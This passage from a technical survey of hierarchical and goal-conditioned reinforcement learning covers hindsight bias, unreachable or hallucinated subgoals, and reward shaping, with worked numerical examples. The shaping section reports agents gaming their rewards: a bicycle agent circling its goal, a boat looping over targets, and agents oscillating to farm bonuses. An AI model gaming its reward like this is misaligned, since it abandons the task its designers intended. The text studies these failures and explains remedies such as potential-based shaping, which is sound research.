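- The 100 jumps produce 500 records, and 140 of them have the far side as their goal, a share of 0.28. (It's a coincidence that the bridge is also worth 0.28.)
- Among records of successful jumps, the share is 1. Among records of failed jumps, it is 0.2.
- Each record's weight is the overall share divided by the share for its outcome. This gives 0.28 for a success and 1.4 for a failure.
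- The weighted successes add up to $50 \times 0.28 = 14$ and the weighted failures to $90 \times 1.4 = 126$. The estimate is $14/140 = 0.10$, which is correct.

In larger problems the shares can't be counted, so the network learns them with a second output. Schramm and colleagues also mix in some random goals, because the method would otherwise sometimes divide by zero.

*USHER* tested its method on a simulated car at a traffic light. The agent trained with HER ran the red light, while the one trained with USHER waited. In another test, a robot threw a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind. A third test used a wheeled robot whose short route to the goal was sometimes blocked.

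| Test | Success with HER | Success with *USHER* |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing robot, simulated | 55% | 75% |
| Wheeled robot, simulated | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| Wheeled robot, physical | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The two physical results differ by only two trials, so the gap could easily be chance. When the short route was blocked, the HER agent kept driving into the obstacle, while the *USHER* agent hit it once and then went round it. The fault is in the HER agent's values, so this is probably not persistence. The two methods did equally well on three deterministic robot-arm tasks. *USHER* needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, although simulation took most of the time in these experiments.

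### Goal-conditioned learning since 2024

Recent work such as *GCHR* (2025) still builds on relabelling. *GCHR* draws its new goals from the states that the agent reaches later in the same episode.

All-goals learning avoids hindsight bias because the agent updates its value for the far side after every jump, including the 90 that fail. The main obstacle has been computation, which grows in proportion to the number of goals if the agent copies each move once for every goal. Matthews and colleagues avoid most of this with a network called LEO, which takes only the state as input and outputs values for all goals at once. With 512 goals, training LEO was 34% slower than learning about one goal per move. Copying every move for every goal was 264 times slower than LEO.

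LEO was tested on Craftax, a survival game that creates a new world for every episode. The goals are conditions such as standing next to a tree or making a diamond pickaxe, and one state can meet several of them, whereas HER assumes that each state achieves a single goal. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, LEO did worse than its base algorithm combined with HER. In the full game with 512 goals, HER helped only slightly, while LEO helped considerably.

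LEO often did worse than other methods on easy goals, probably because the network must calculate values for every goal even though the agent pursues only one. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it. On the goal of collecting a piece of coal, the ordinary network never succeeded alone. In the combined agent, LEO soon learned a poor way to get coal, and the ordinary network learned from those examples until it was much better at the task than LEO. The combined agent did best in both versions of the game. On mazes for a four-legged robot, LEO beat every other method in the smaller maze, but did about as well as HER and contrastive learning in the larger one.

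Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish states that followed a given action from states picked at random, and uses the network's scores as goal-conditioned values. It can handle many goals with little computation, but like HER it assumes that each state achieves a single goal.

Other methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, without further contact with the environment. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built OGBench, a benchmark for this with 85 datasets. The recordings contain no rewards, and the agent has to learn to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. The table shows success rates in mazes for three of the six methods they tested. QRL treats values as distances, CRL is the contrastive method, and HIQL derives a two-level policy from a single value function.

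| Robot and maze | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large maze | 86% | 39% | 58% |
| Point, same size with teleporters | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Four-legged, large maze | 75% | 83% | 91% |
| Four-legged, same size with teleporters | 35% | 53% | 42% |
| Four-legged, giant maze | 14% | 16% | 65% |
| Four-legged, giant maze, short recordings only | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 1% | 3% | 12% |

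The teleporters send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end, so an agent that assumes it will get a good exit will often get stuck. QRL was the best of the six methods in the large point maze but the worst in the point maze with teleporters. Park and colleagues attribute this optimism to methods that assume the environment is deterministic. The error resembles hindsight bias but has a different cause.

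Almost every method failed on the longest tasks, and none of the six ever succeeded in arranging four cubes with a robot arm. Part of the difficulty may be that a network's errors can easily hide the small differences in value between states far from the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004, and a state one step closer is worth only 1% more. HIQL may do better because its upper level needs to compare only states that are many steps apart. These scores are for the methods available when the benchmark came out, and later methods may have done better.

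### Reachable and worthwhile

The recordings in *OGBench* have no task reward, and the agent can still learn a value for every pair of state and goal. If the pseudo-reward is 1 on arrival, that value is

$$V(s,g) = E\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the agent takes to reach $g$, and $\gamma^T$ counts as 0 if it never arrives. The value measures only how soon and how reliably the agent gets there.

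$V(s,g)$ does not include how much the goal is worth to the task, so let $W(g)$ be the expected task return from the moment the agent reaches $g$. If no task reward arrives on the way, the option value of heading for $g$ is $V(s,g) \times W(g)$. The table shows three possible goals for a delivery robot, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Goal | Steps away | Goal-conditioned value | Worth to the task | Option value |
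|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairwell | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Charging dock | 3 | 0.73 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Loading bay | 10 | 0.35 | 10 | 3.49 |

A robot that picked the goal with the highest goal-conditioned value would go to the stairwell.

Hindsight bias can make the upper policy choose the wrong option even if its estimate of each goal's worth is exact. Suppose the far side of the ravine is also worth 10, but jumping is the only way there. The true option value is $0.09 \times 10 = 0.9$, less than that of the dock. The biased value raises this to about 3.2, so the upper policy would choose the jump over the dock. Learning the option values directly from the task reward would eventually correct the error.

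We can now apply the decoupling test. Each row makes one change and lets the agent relearn.

| Change | Goal-conditioned values | Option values |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to the loading bay no longer earn anything | none changes | the loading bay's falls to 0 |
| The task charges 1 for crossing a wet floor on the way to the dock | none changes | the dock's falls |
| A door on the way to the loading bay locks, and the detour adds 5 steps | the loading bay's falls to 0.21 | the loading bay's falls to 2.06 |

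The last row changes the environment instead of the task reward. The goal-conditioned values change in response, so they do depend on experience, but not on the task reward. The values of a MAXQ subtask and an option's subgoal values depend on it partly, because they include the reward collected on the way. A purely goal-conditioned policy takes the shortest route through the wet floor, however large the penalty.

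*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) studies an agent with one policy for each state, which receives a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching that state. Higher levels choose sequences of these states to maximise the task reward. Once the agent finds a reward, it already has policies for reaching it, and, as with feudal workers, the policies remain useful when the reward moves.

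A designer can also deliberately put the task reward into a goal-conditioned value. Matthews and colleagues allow a goal to be any reward function, so one of LEO's outputs could be the value of the task itself. Changing the task reward should then change only that output, apart from side effects on the other goals' outputs from sharing a network. The single-task versions of *OGBench* similarly fix one goal and relabel all the recordings with the reward for it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses these versions to test ordinary reward-maximising methods. An agent trained this way learns an ordinary task value, which it has to relearn if the goal changes.

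The other two tests depend on whoever supplies the goal. If the robot is given the stairwell as its goal, it will go there efficiently, which is misdirection. If the loading bay closes while the robot is on its way there, it will keep going until it receives a new goal. Because the goal is an input to the network, the robot can then change course on the next step without retraining.

In *OGBench*, a goal is a complete state, so a robot given a state with the drawer open and the arm raised has to raise its arm even if the user only wants the drawer open. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, add an input that marks which variables count, so the user can ask for the open drawer alone. During training, each relabelled success then counts for every state that matches it on the marked variables. Across *OGBench* tasks and five learning methods, this improved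 performance where irrelevant variables had held the agent back, and one trained model could handle several such requests.

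## Subgoals that are unreachable or badly chosen

Subgoals can be unreachable or badly chosen for several reasons, and fixing one of these problems does little for the others. Training the worker better solves some of them and makes others worse.

### An ending that the robot can satisfy by leaving

The robot in the two-room maze has no West move, so it can't go back once it is in the right room. Dietterich considers a programmer who adds West and defines the right room's subtask the same way as the left room's, so that the subtask succeeds if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room.

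Just beyond the upper door, the goal is two moves away and the door behind the robot is one move away. Each move gives a reward of −1 and both endings have a pseudo-reward of 0. Reaching the goal is therefore worth −2 and leaving is worth −1, so the robot leaves. Root then calls Exit, which takes the robot back through the door in one move, and Root calls the right room's subtask again. The robot goes back and forth forever, and the same happens from all but a few cells near the goal.

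Every subtask succeeds every time. After 50 round trips, the robot has completed 100 subtasks and collected a task reward of −100. Root's value estimates correctly keep falling, but Root has only one subtask to call in each room, so choosing again after every move would not help.

Dietterich's cure is to count only the goal as success in the right room, so that leaving brings a penalty. The size of the penalty matters:

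| Pseudo-reward for leaving | Just beyond the upper door | Just beyond the lower door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | leave (−1 against −2) | leave (−1 against −6) |
| −3 | go to the goal (−4 against −2) | leave (−4 against −6) |
| −100 | go to the goal (−101 against −2) | go to the goal (−101 against −6) |

With a penalty of 3, a robot that enters through the lower door still goes back and forth through it. The penalty has to be more than 5 to stop this, and Dietterich's usual penalty of 100 is far above that.

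The designer is at fault, because both subtasks work exactly as defined. Training makes the robot worse, because a robot that moved at random would eventually reach the goal by accident, whereas the trained robot never does. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in his own experiments and warns that they can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

### Orders the worker can't carry out

A manager that can choose any state as a subgoal can choose one that the worker can't reach in time. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, ran into this problem while developing hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), the method on which Liu and Jing later tested execution loss. In HAC, each level chooses a state for the level below to reach, and the lowest level moves the robot. The level below has at most $H$ attempts before the level above chooses again.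 A manager receives a reward of −1 for each subgoal that leaves the manager's own goal unmet and 0 for the subgoal that meets it.

An untrained worker misses most of its subgoals, and a manager that learned from those misses would undervalue good subgoals that the worker can't reach yet. HAC avoids this by changing the manager's training data. If the manager chooses state A as the subgoal and the robot ends up in state B, HAC records B as the subgoal. A worker that always reached its subgoals would have produced the same record if given B, so the manager can learn which states lead to the goal while the worker is still learning to reach them.

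After the rewriting, however, the manager's memory contains only subgoals that the worker reached within $H$ attempts. The manager's network still gives a value to every other state, including states fifty moves away, but these values are guesses that no record corrects. When Levy and colleagues trained agents this way, the upper levels always learned to set unreachable subgoals, to which they assigned high values.

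Their remedy is to test some of the orders:

1. The agent picks 30% of the manager's orders as tests.
2. During a test, the levels below follow their learned policies exactly, without the random variation that they normally add in order to explore.
3. If the worker misses the subgoal, the manager gets an extra record with the original order, a reward of $-H$ and no value for anything afterwards.

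Suppose $H$ is 5 and the best route to a flag takes three subgoals, with rewards of −1, −1 and 0. The manager's values for its first subgoal then depend on what its records contain. The sums below are undiscounted.

| First order | Records for that order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A state on the route that the worker can reach | arrivals only | −2 |
| A state on the route that a perfect worker could reach but this one often misses | nine arrivals for each failed test | −2.3 |
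| The flag itself, 15 moves away | failed tests only | −5 |

The value in the second row rises as the worker improves, because the worker fails fewer tests and the old penalties drop out of the memory. More skill therefore helps with difficult orders, but not with the flag, which no worker could reach in five moves. That error comes from the manager, which relied on values for orders it had no evidence about.

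Testing also reduces the bias that hindsight relabelling causes when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the manager sets the far side of the ravine as the subgoal 100 times, and the worker jumps each time but lands there only 10 times. Without tests, the manager's data for that subgoal contain 10 arrivals and no failures. With tests, about 30 of the jumps are tested and about 27 of those fail, so the data also contain about 27 penalties.

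Levy and colleagues also tried penalising every missed subgoal, whether or not the worker was exploring. This performed much worse than subgoal testing. They suggest that exploration makes the worker miss distant subgoals most often, so the manager learns to set only nearby ones and then needs long sequences of subgoals, which take longer to learn.

In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, HAC agents with three levels beat those with two, and those with two beat a flat agent that used hindsight relabelling. Liu and Jing later showed that HAC agents do better still when they choose a new subgoal at every step. This limits how long the worker spends on a subgoal it can't reach, but it doesn't correct the manager's values.

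In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced an adjacency constraint, which limits the manager's subgoals to states that the agent could reach within $k$ steps, where $k$ is the number of steps each subgoal lasts. They train a separate network to tell nearby pairs of states from distant ones, and the manager loses reward when it chooses a state that the network classifies as too far away.

They prove that the constraint does not rule out an optimal policy in deterministic environments. If the goal is 40 moves away and $k$ is 10, the best route passes through states 10, 20 and 30 moves along it, and the manager can choose each of these as a subgoal in turn. When moves are unreliable, there may be no state that the worker is sure to reach in ten steps, and the proof no longer applies. The constraint also doesn't ensure that a subgoal is useful, so the manager can still send the delivery robot to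 the stairwell if it is nearby.

### Orders that change meaning as the worker learns

HAC trains its manager as if the worker were already optimal. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, which instead trains the manager on the worker's current behavior. This is difficult because the worker keeps changing.

Every $c$ steps, HIRO's manager sets a subgoal, expressed as a desired change in the robot's state, such as moving five units east. If the robot moves two units east, the subgoal becomes three units east, so the target stays in the same place. The worker's pseudo-reward is the negative distance between the state it reaches and the target. This pseudo-reward contains no task reward, and it gives the worker a learning signal on every step, even before the agent has earned any task reward.

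The agent learns from stored experience, which takes fewer trials than learning only from what has just happened, but the records can become outdated as the worker improves. For example, early in training the manager might order the worker to move five units east, and the worker might stumble and move only 0.6. A week later, the worker can walk five units easily, but the manager may still avoid that order because of the old record. Dayan and Hinton's system would have discarded that record.

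HIRO keeps the experience and changes the order in the record. The agent looks for an order that would make the present worker do what the old worker did. It compares ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually happened, and eight drawn at random around that change. For each candidate $\tilde g$ it computes

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\left\| a_i - \mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\right\|^2$$

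where $a_i$ is the stored action at step $i$, $s_i$ is the stored state, and $\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ is the action that the present worker would take there under that candidate. The agent keeps the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose the stretch in the example lasts three steps, with stored pushes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and each push moves the robot a distance equal to its size. Suppose also that the current worker spreads the remaining distance evenly over the remaining steps and can push at most 1 per step.

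| Candidate order | What the present worker would do | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units (the original) | 1, 1, 1 | 1.94 |
| 1.2 units | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 units (what happened) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.01 |

The stored transition now pairs a subgoal of 0.6 units with a movement of 0.6 units, which is accurate for the current worker, and an earlier failure no longer counts against the five-unit subgoal.

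Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which had to walk round a maze, push a block out of its way, and push a block into a gap to use as a bridge. HIRO learned successful policies from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real time, on tasks that the existing non-hierarchical methods could not solve.

Later comparisons disagree about whether HAC's or HIRO's way of relabelling subgoals is better. Levy and colleagues found that two-level HAC beat HIRO on a pendulum, a robot arm and an ant task. However, they compared whole agents, and unlike HIRO, HAC also relabels the goals themselves in hindsight, which helps a great deal when reward is rare. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that both methods learned faster than no relabelling on a U-shaped ant maze, and that HIRO's did better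 than HAC's. This comparison varied only the relabelling method, so it is better evidence about relabelling, but it covers only one maze. *SHIRO* (2022) kept HIRO's correction, added a reward for varied behaviour, and reported that the agent needed less data on the maze, pushing and bridge tasks.

This problem comes from training the manager and the worker at the same time from stored experience. Each improvement in the worker makes more of the old records inaccurate, which harms the manager for a while. Once the worker stops changing, the records stay accurate and its skill only helps the manager. Klissarov and colleagues still list this kind of instability among the field's open challenges.

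### A goal space that leaves out what matters

HIRO's goals are positions of the ant's body and joints. When the state is a camera image, a manager that used the full state as its goal space would have to generate a target image for every subgoal. Designers therefore often compress the state into a few numbers and let the manager choose a point in that smaller space. Some tasks depend on a distinction that the compression removes, so the manager cannot express it in a subgoal.

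Suppose a robot has to take a key from a shelf and unlock a door, but the goal space contains only the robot's position. The manager can set the shelf or the door as a subgoal, but it can't specify that the robot should be holding the key. The worker therefore goes to the shelf, which achieves its subgoal, and leaves the key there. The door stays locked even if the manager and the worker are both as good as they can be.

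Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much reward such a compression can lose. They define the loss as the largest difference in value, over all starting states, between the best policy that can use any behaviour during each order and the best policy whose manager can only name points in the goal space.

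Their bound depends on whether some order can reproduce the effect of each possible behaviour. In the simplest case, where an order lasts one step, they compare the chances of each next state after a given action with the chances after the best matching order. The measure is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. It is 0 if the outcomes are equally likely under both and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, then

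$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that one step can give. The order doesn't need to cause the same action, only the same effect.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is 180, so the loss is at most 1.8 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Values lie between −10 and 10, so no loss can exceed 20, and the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.11. For the step in which the robot takes the key, $\varepsilon$ is 1, because a robot with the key and one without it are never in the same state.

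For orders that last $c$ steps, Nachum and colleagues prove a similar bound whose factor simplifies to

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma^c)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

At $c = 10$ this factor is about 28, compared with 180. But $\varepsilon$ now measures how well one order can reproduce ten steps of behaviour, averaged over those steps with 39% of the weight on the last. Ten steps are harder to match than a single action, so the smaller factor doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

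The bound also gives a way to learn the goal space. The agent trains the compression to place the states that follow a sequence of actions close to a point predicted from the starting state and those actions, and to place randomly drawn states far from that point. Behaviours that lead to different places then tend to get different goals. The guarantee requires a worker reward slightly different from plain distance to the goal. It also covers the worst case over all states and behaviours, whereas in practice the agent trains on an average over its stored experience. Nachum and colleagues reported better results on difficult navigation tasks than with earlier ways of choosing the goal space.

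The fault lies with the designer if the goal space is fixed by hand, and with the representation if the agent learns it. A more skilled worker doesn't help, because the bound already assumes a worker that carries out its subgoals perfectly. In the key example, more skill may even hurt, since a clumsy worker might knock the key loose by accident, while a skilled one takes the shortest path and touches nothing.

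If the goal space is learned while the manager is using it, subgoals can again change meaning. The point (2, 5) refers to a different place after the mapping from states to points changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, found that this severely hinders the manager's exploration when reward is rare, and added a training term that keeps the space stable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, mapped each state to a probability distribution over points instead of a single point, to allow for uncertainty about the mapping. They reported better results than earlier methods in standard tasks and in environments with random events.

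### Imagined subgoals that don't exist

Some agents use a learned generator, a network that produces candidate states for the agent to aim at. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the generator produces a state that the agent can never reach. It distinguishes states that don't exist in the environment from states that exist but can't be reached from where the agent is now.

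The small game SwordShieldMonster was built to show two kinds of unreachable subgoal. The agent crosses a grid scattered with lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then defeats a monster, which gives the only reward. The episode ends if the agent touches lava or approaches the monster without both items. The first kind of unreachable subgoal is a state that doesn't exist, such as a grid with no agent in it. The second is a state that the agent can't reach from its current one. For example, the agent can't drop items, so once it picks up the sword, it can't reach any state where it lacks the sword.

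A subgoal's value depends on what the agent could do from there, so an imagined state can look excellent even if the agent can't reach it. Suppose the generator proposes a state next to the monster with both items in hand, which is unreachable from the agent's present position. That state is worth 0.9 to the task. The true goal-conditioned value of reaching it is 0, but a network never trained on unreachable goals might estimate 0.5, which makes the subgoal appear to be worth $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. A reachable subgoal, picking up the sword four moves away, might be worth only $0.9^4 \times 0.28 = 0.18$, so the agent heads for the imagined state.

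Hindsight relabelling doesn't correct this estimate, because it never trains the network on unreachable states. In these tests, only about 3% of the generator's candidates were non-existent and about 5% were out of reach. But if errors are independent, an agent that compares 20 candidates at this combined 8% error rate will have at least one bad candidate about 81% of the time. It then picks the candidate with the highest estimated value, which favours overestimates.

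Zhao and colleagues attach an evaluator to the agent, a second network that estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a given target. After each move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent updates the estimate with

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

$D(s',g)$ is 0 if the move reached the subgoal and infinite if the episode ended without reaching it. The estimates converge for a reachable subgoal because the chain of updates ends at 0. The chain never ends for an unreachable subgoal, so each round of updates adds 1 and the estimate keeps growing. The critic outputs a probability for each number of steps up to 16 and puts all longer distances in the last bin. The agent rejects subgoals that it is unlikely to reach.

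The evaluator needs examples of impossible targets, so Zhao and colleagues train it on a mixture:

- Half of its targets are states from the same episode, as in ordinary relabelling.
- A quarter are states from other episodes of the same task. A state with only the shield, from an episode where the agent picked up the shield first, shows the evaluator what can't be reached by an agent that already has the sword.
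- A quarter come straight from the generator, which includes states that don't exist.

The researchers tested the evaluator on two agents from earlier work. Skipper builds a graph of candidate states and plans a route through it, while LEAP searches for a sequence of subgoals that leads to the goal. Each agent trained on 50 grids of 12 by 12 squares for 1.5 million steps. Skipper was then tested on new grids with more or less lava, where it started with neither item at the edge furthest from the monster. Averaged over 20 runs, Skipper with the evaluator aimed at impossible states much less often and did better on the new grids.

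Imagined states harmed LEAP more, because one bad subgoal ruins the whole sequence. If 8% of subgoals were bad, 22% of randomly drawn three-subgoal sequences would contain at least one bad subgoal. LEAP failed so often on the large grids that Zhao and colleagues used 8-by-8 grids instead, where the evaluator again reduced bad plans and improved results.

The best training mixture depended on the environment. In a simpler game where the agent always has both items, the only impossible states are ones that don't exist, and training on the generator's own outputs worked best. In SwordShieldMonster, Skipper did best with examples from other episodes. A designer who knows which kind of error to expect can choose the mixture accordingly. Zhao and colleagues didn't want to assume this knowledge, so they used the three-part mixture by default.

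Imagined states also spoil learning in agents that train on simulated experience. Dyna, a method from 1991, updates its values using moves generated by a learned model. If the model predicts a next state that can't follow from the current one, the agent learns a false value, which then spreads to other states through later updates. Zhao and colleagues cancelled any update whose next state had less than a 5% chance of following in one step, which significantly improved Dyna's performance on the training grids.

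All these failures come from the manager, specifically from the generator that supplies its subgoals and the estimate that lets them through. A more skilled worker doesn't help, because no worker can reach a state that doesn't exist. It could even do harm if its pseudo-reward is for getting closer to the subgoal, as in HIRO, because it would reliably bring the robot to the real state nearest the imagined one. If the imagined state lies in the middle of the lava, that real state could be dangerous.

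Zhao and colleagues also considered goals that stand for a set of states, such as any square within one move of a target. They prove that such a goal is impossible only if every state in the set is. Broader goals are therefore less vulnerable to imagined states. In Dietterich's maze, though, the broad subgoal of reaching the goal or leaving the room sent the robot back and forth, so a designer who widens a goal to make it reachable also has to check that every state in it serves the task.

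The researchers ran the main experiments in small grids because they could compute exactly which states were reachable there. They also attached the evaluator to DreamerV2, the flat agent that Hafner and colleagues compared with Director, but lacked the computing power to report results. They list Director among the agents whose goals may be unreachable, but did not test it. A later thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), divides impossible targets the same way and uses the same remedy.

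## When subgoal reward is added to the task's reward

FuN's worker learned from a sum of task reward and pseudo-reward, but its manager still learned from the task reward alone. Many agents have no manager, and a single learner maximises the sum of the task reward and an extra reward for useful steps. Adding this extra reward is called reward shaping. It speeds up learning because the agent receives some reward before it first completes the task. But the learner can't distinguish the two rewards, and no other part of the agent can detect when a subgoal no longer helps complete the task.

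### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, when the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal instead of for reaching it, it learned to circle the goal at varying distances and collect reward indefinitely. They also describe a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished a lap.

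Circling gives the agent a net reward only if the reward for riding towards the goal exceeds the penalty for riding away. According to *reward shaping* (2021), a set of notes, the bicycle agent received no penalty for riding away. If the agent receives 1 for each metre it moves closer, a lap from 30 metres from the goal to 20 and back earns it 10. With a penalty of 1 for each metre it moves away, the lap would earn it 0.

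### A bonus that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this bonus to the task reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policy for the task is then also the best policy for the total. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

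$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\right] + \cdots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When the discounted bonuses are added up, every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The sum is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the designer sets the potential of every ending state to 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to 0 as $T$ grows, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent can't change the state it starts in, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The value of each action changes from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of actions in each state stays the same.

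The chain of hall, landing and room shows how this bonus differs from a plain one. The room is worth 10, the side door in the hall is worth 3, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the agent can also walk back from the landing to the hall, and the designer wants to encourage it to visit the landing. A plain bonus adds 3 to the reward for every arrival there. The cancelling form gives the landing a potential of 3 and every other state a potential of 0, so walking from the hall to the landing adds $0.9 \times 3 - 0 = 2.7$, and leaving the landing subtracts 3.

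| Course of action from the hall | Task reward only | With the plain bonus | With the cancelling bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the room | 9 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9 |
| Take the side door | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Walk back and forth forever | 0 | 3 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 15.8 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the agent walks back and forth between the hall and the landing and never enters the room. In the last column, on each round trip the agent earns 2.7 on the way out and loses $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ on the way back.

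A plain bonus doesn't always do harm. In this chain, any bonus below about 2.1 leaves the room as the best choice. But a bonus of 2 would cause the loop if the room were worth only 5, because going to the room would be worth $2 + 4.5 = 6.5$ and walking back and forth 10.5. In the other half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues showed that any bonus without the cancelling form may make the agent's policy worse, unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes to the reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

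Paying the plain bonus only once per episode would stop the loop, but the bonus could still misdirect the agent. Suppose someone empties the room. Taking the side door at once is worth 3. Visiting the landing first, then coming back and taking the side door, is worth $3 + 0.81 \times 3 = 5.43$ to the agent, so it makes the detour and its task return falls from 3 to 2.43. With the cancelling bonus, the detour is worth only 2.43 to the agent, so it takes the side door immediately.

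The zero potential at the endings also matters, because no later step cancels a bonus received there. If the designer gave the state beyond the side door a potential of 10, the agent would value the side door at $3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$ and would choose it over the room.

### What the cancelling bonus changes

Since the best policy stays the same, the bonus can only affect how the agent learns it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with a cancelling bonus makes the same updates as one with no bonus whose Q values start at the potentials. On the first trip through the chain, with a learning rate of 0.5, the hall entry changes as follows:

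- With the bonus, all entries start at 0, and the hall entry rises to $0.5 \times 2.7 = 1.35$.
- Without the bonus, the landing entries start at 3, and the hall entry rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 1.35$.

In the original table the hall entry was still 0 after the first trip. The bonus therefore works like an initial guess about which states are valuable, and experience can correct it. By the test for decoupling, the agent's values depend on the task reward in the same way as before, except that each state's values are shifted by a constant.

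The most helpful potential is the true value of each state. With potentials of 9 for the hall and 10 for the landing, walking towards the room gives a total reward of 0 at each step. Taking the side door gives $3 - 9 = -6$, and walking back from the landing gives $0.9 \times 9 - 10 = -1.9$. The agent could then act well by considering only its next reward. But a designer who knew those values would have solved the task already. The pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 that repaired Dietterich's maze had the same problem. In practice, the designer guesses the potentials, and Ng and colleagues give methods for building them from distances and from subgoals.

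### How a little of the wrong reward does a lot of harm

Designers who reward progress often assume that at worst the agent will do the task the way they imagined it, a little too faithfully. Marklund and colleagues construct an example in which a slight mistake gives the worst possible result. It has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- In the common state the reward is 0. Moving succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and takes the agent to the instrumental goal.
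- At the instrumental goal the reward is −1. The agent can stay there, or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal the reward is $M$, a large number. The agent then returns to the common state.

The task is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. The best policy always moves. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/50 and $M$ is 20, a full round takes 52 steps on average, 50 of them in the common state, and earns $20 - 1 = 19$, or 0.37 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, which averages −1 per step.

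Suppose a designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of $M/20$, which is 1 here, because reaching it is a step towards the terminal goal. A full round now earns 21 in 52 steps, or 0.40 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step, so the agent stays. Its true average reward is −1. The terminal goal's reward is still twenty times the instrumental goal's, but the agent can collect it only once in 52 steps.

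Marklund and colleagues derive a condition in the 2025 preprint that implies this bonus misleads the agent whenever the average wait in the common state is longer than 19 steps, however large $M$ is. With a wait of 15 steps, the agent would earn $21/17 = 1.24$ per step over a round and would keep going.

The general result concerns a reward that mixes up a state's reward with its value. Write $r$ for the true reward and $V_*$ for the value of each state under the best policy, measured as the future reward above the long-run average. A mistaken reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if, after rescaling and shifting,

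$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0$ the reward is correct, and at $\beta = 1$ the agent treats every means as an end. With the same $M$ and $\varepsilon$, and the common state's value set to 0, the mixture gives these rewards:

| $\beta$ | Reward at the instrumental goal | Reward at the terminal goal | Per step, always moving | Per step, staying at the instrumental goal | Agent's choice |
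|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.37 | −1 | keep moving |
| 0.05 | −0.04 | 19.98 | 0.38 | −0.04 | keep moving |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 19.96 | 0.40 | 0.93 | stay |
| 1 | 18.27 | 19.63 | 0.73 | 18.27 | stay |

The change happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.07. A small share of value is enough because the instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal, so its value is almost as high despite its far lower reward.

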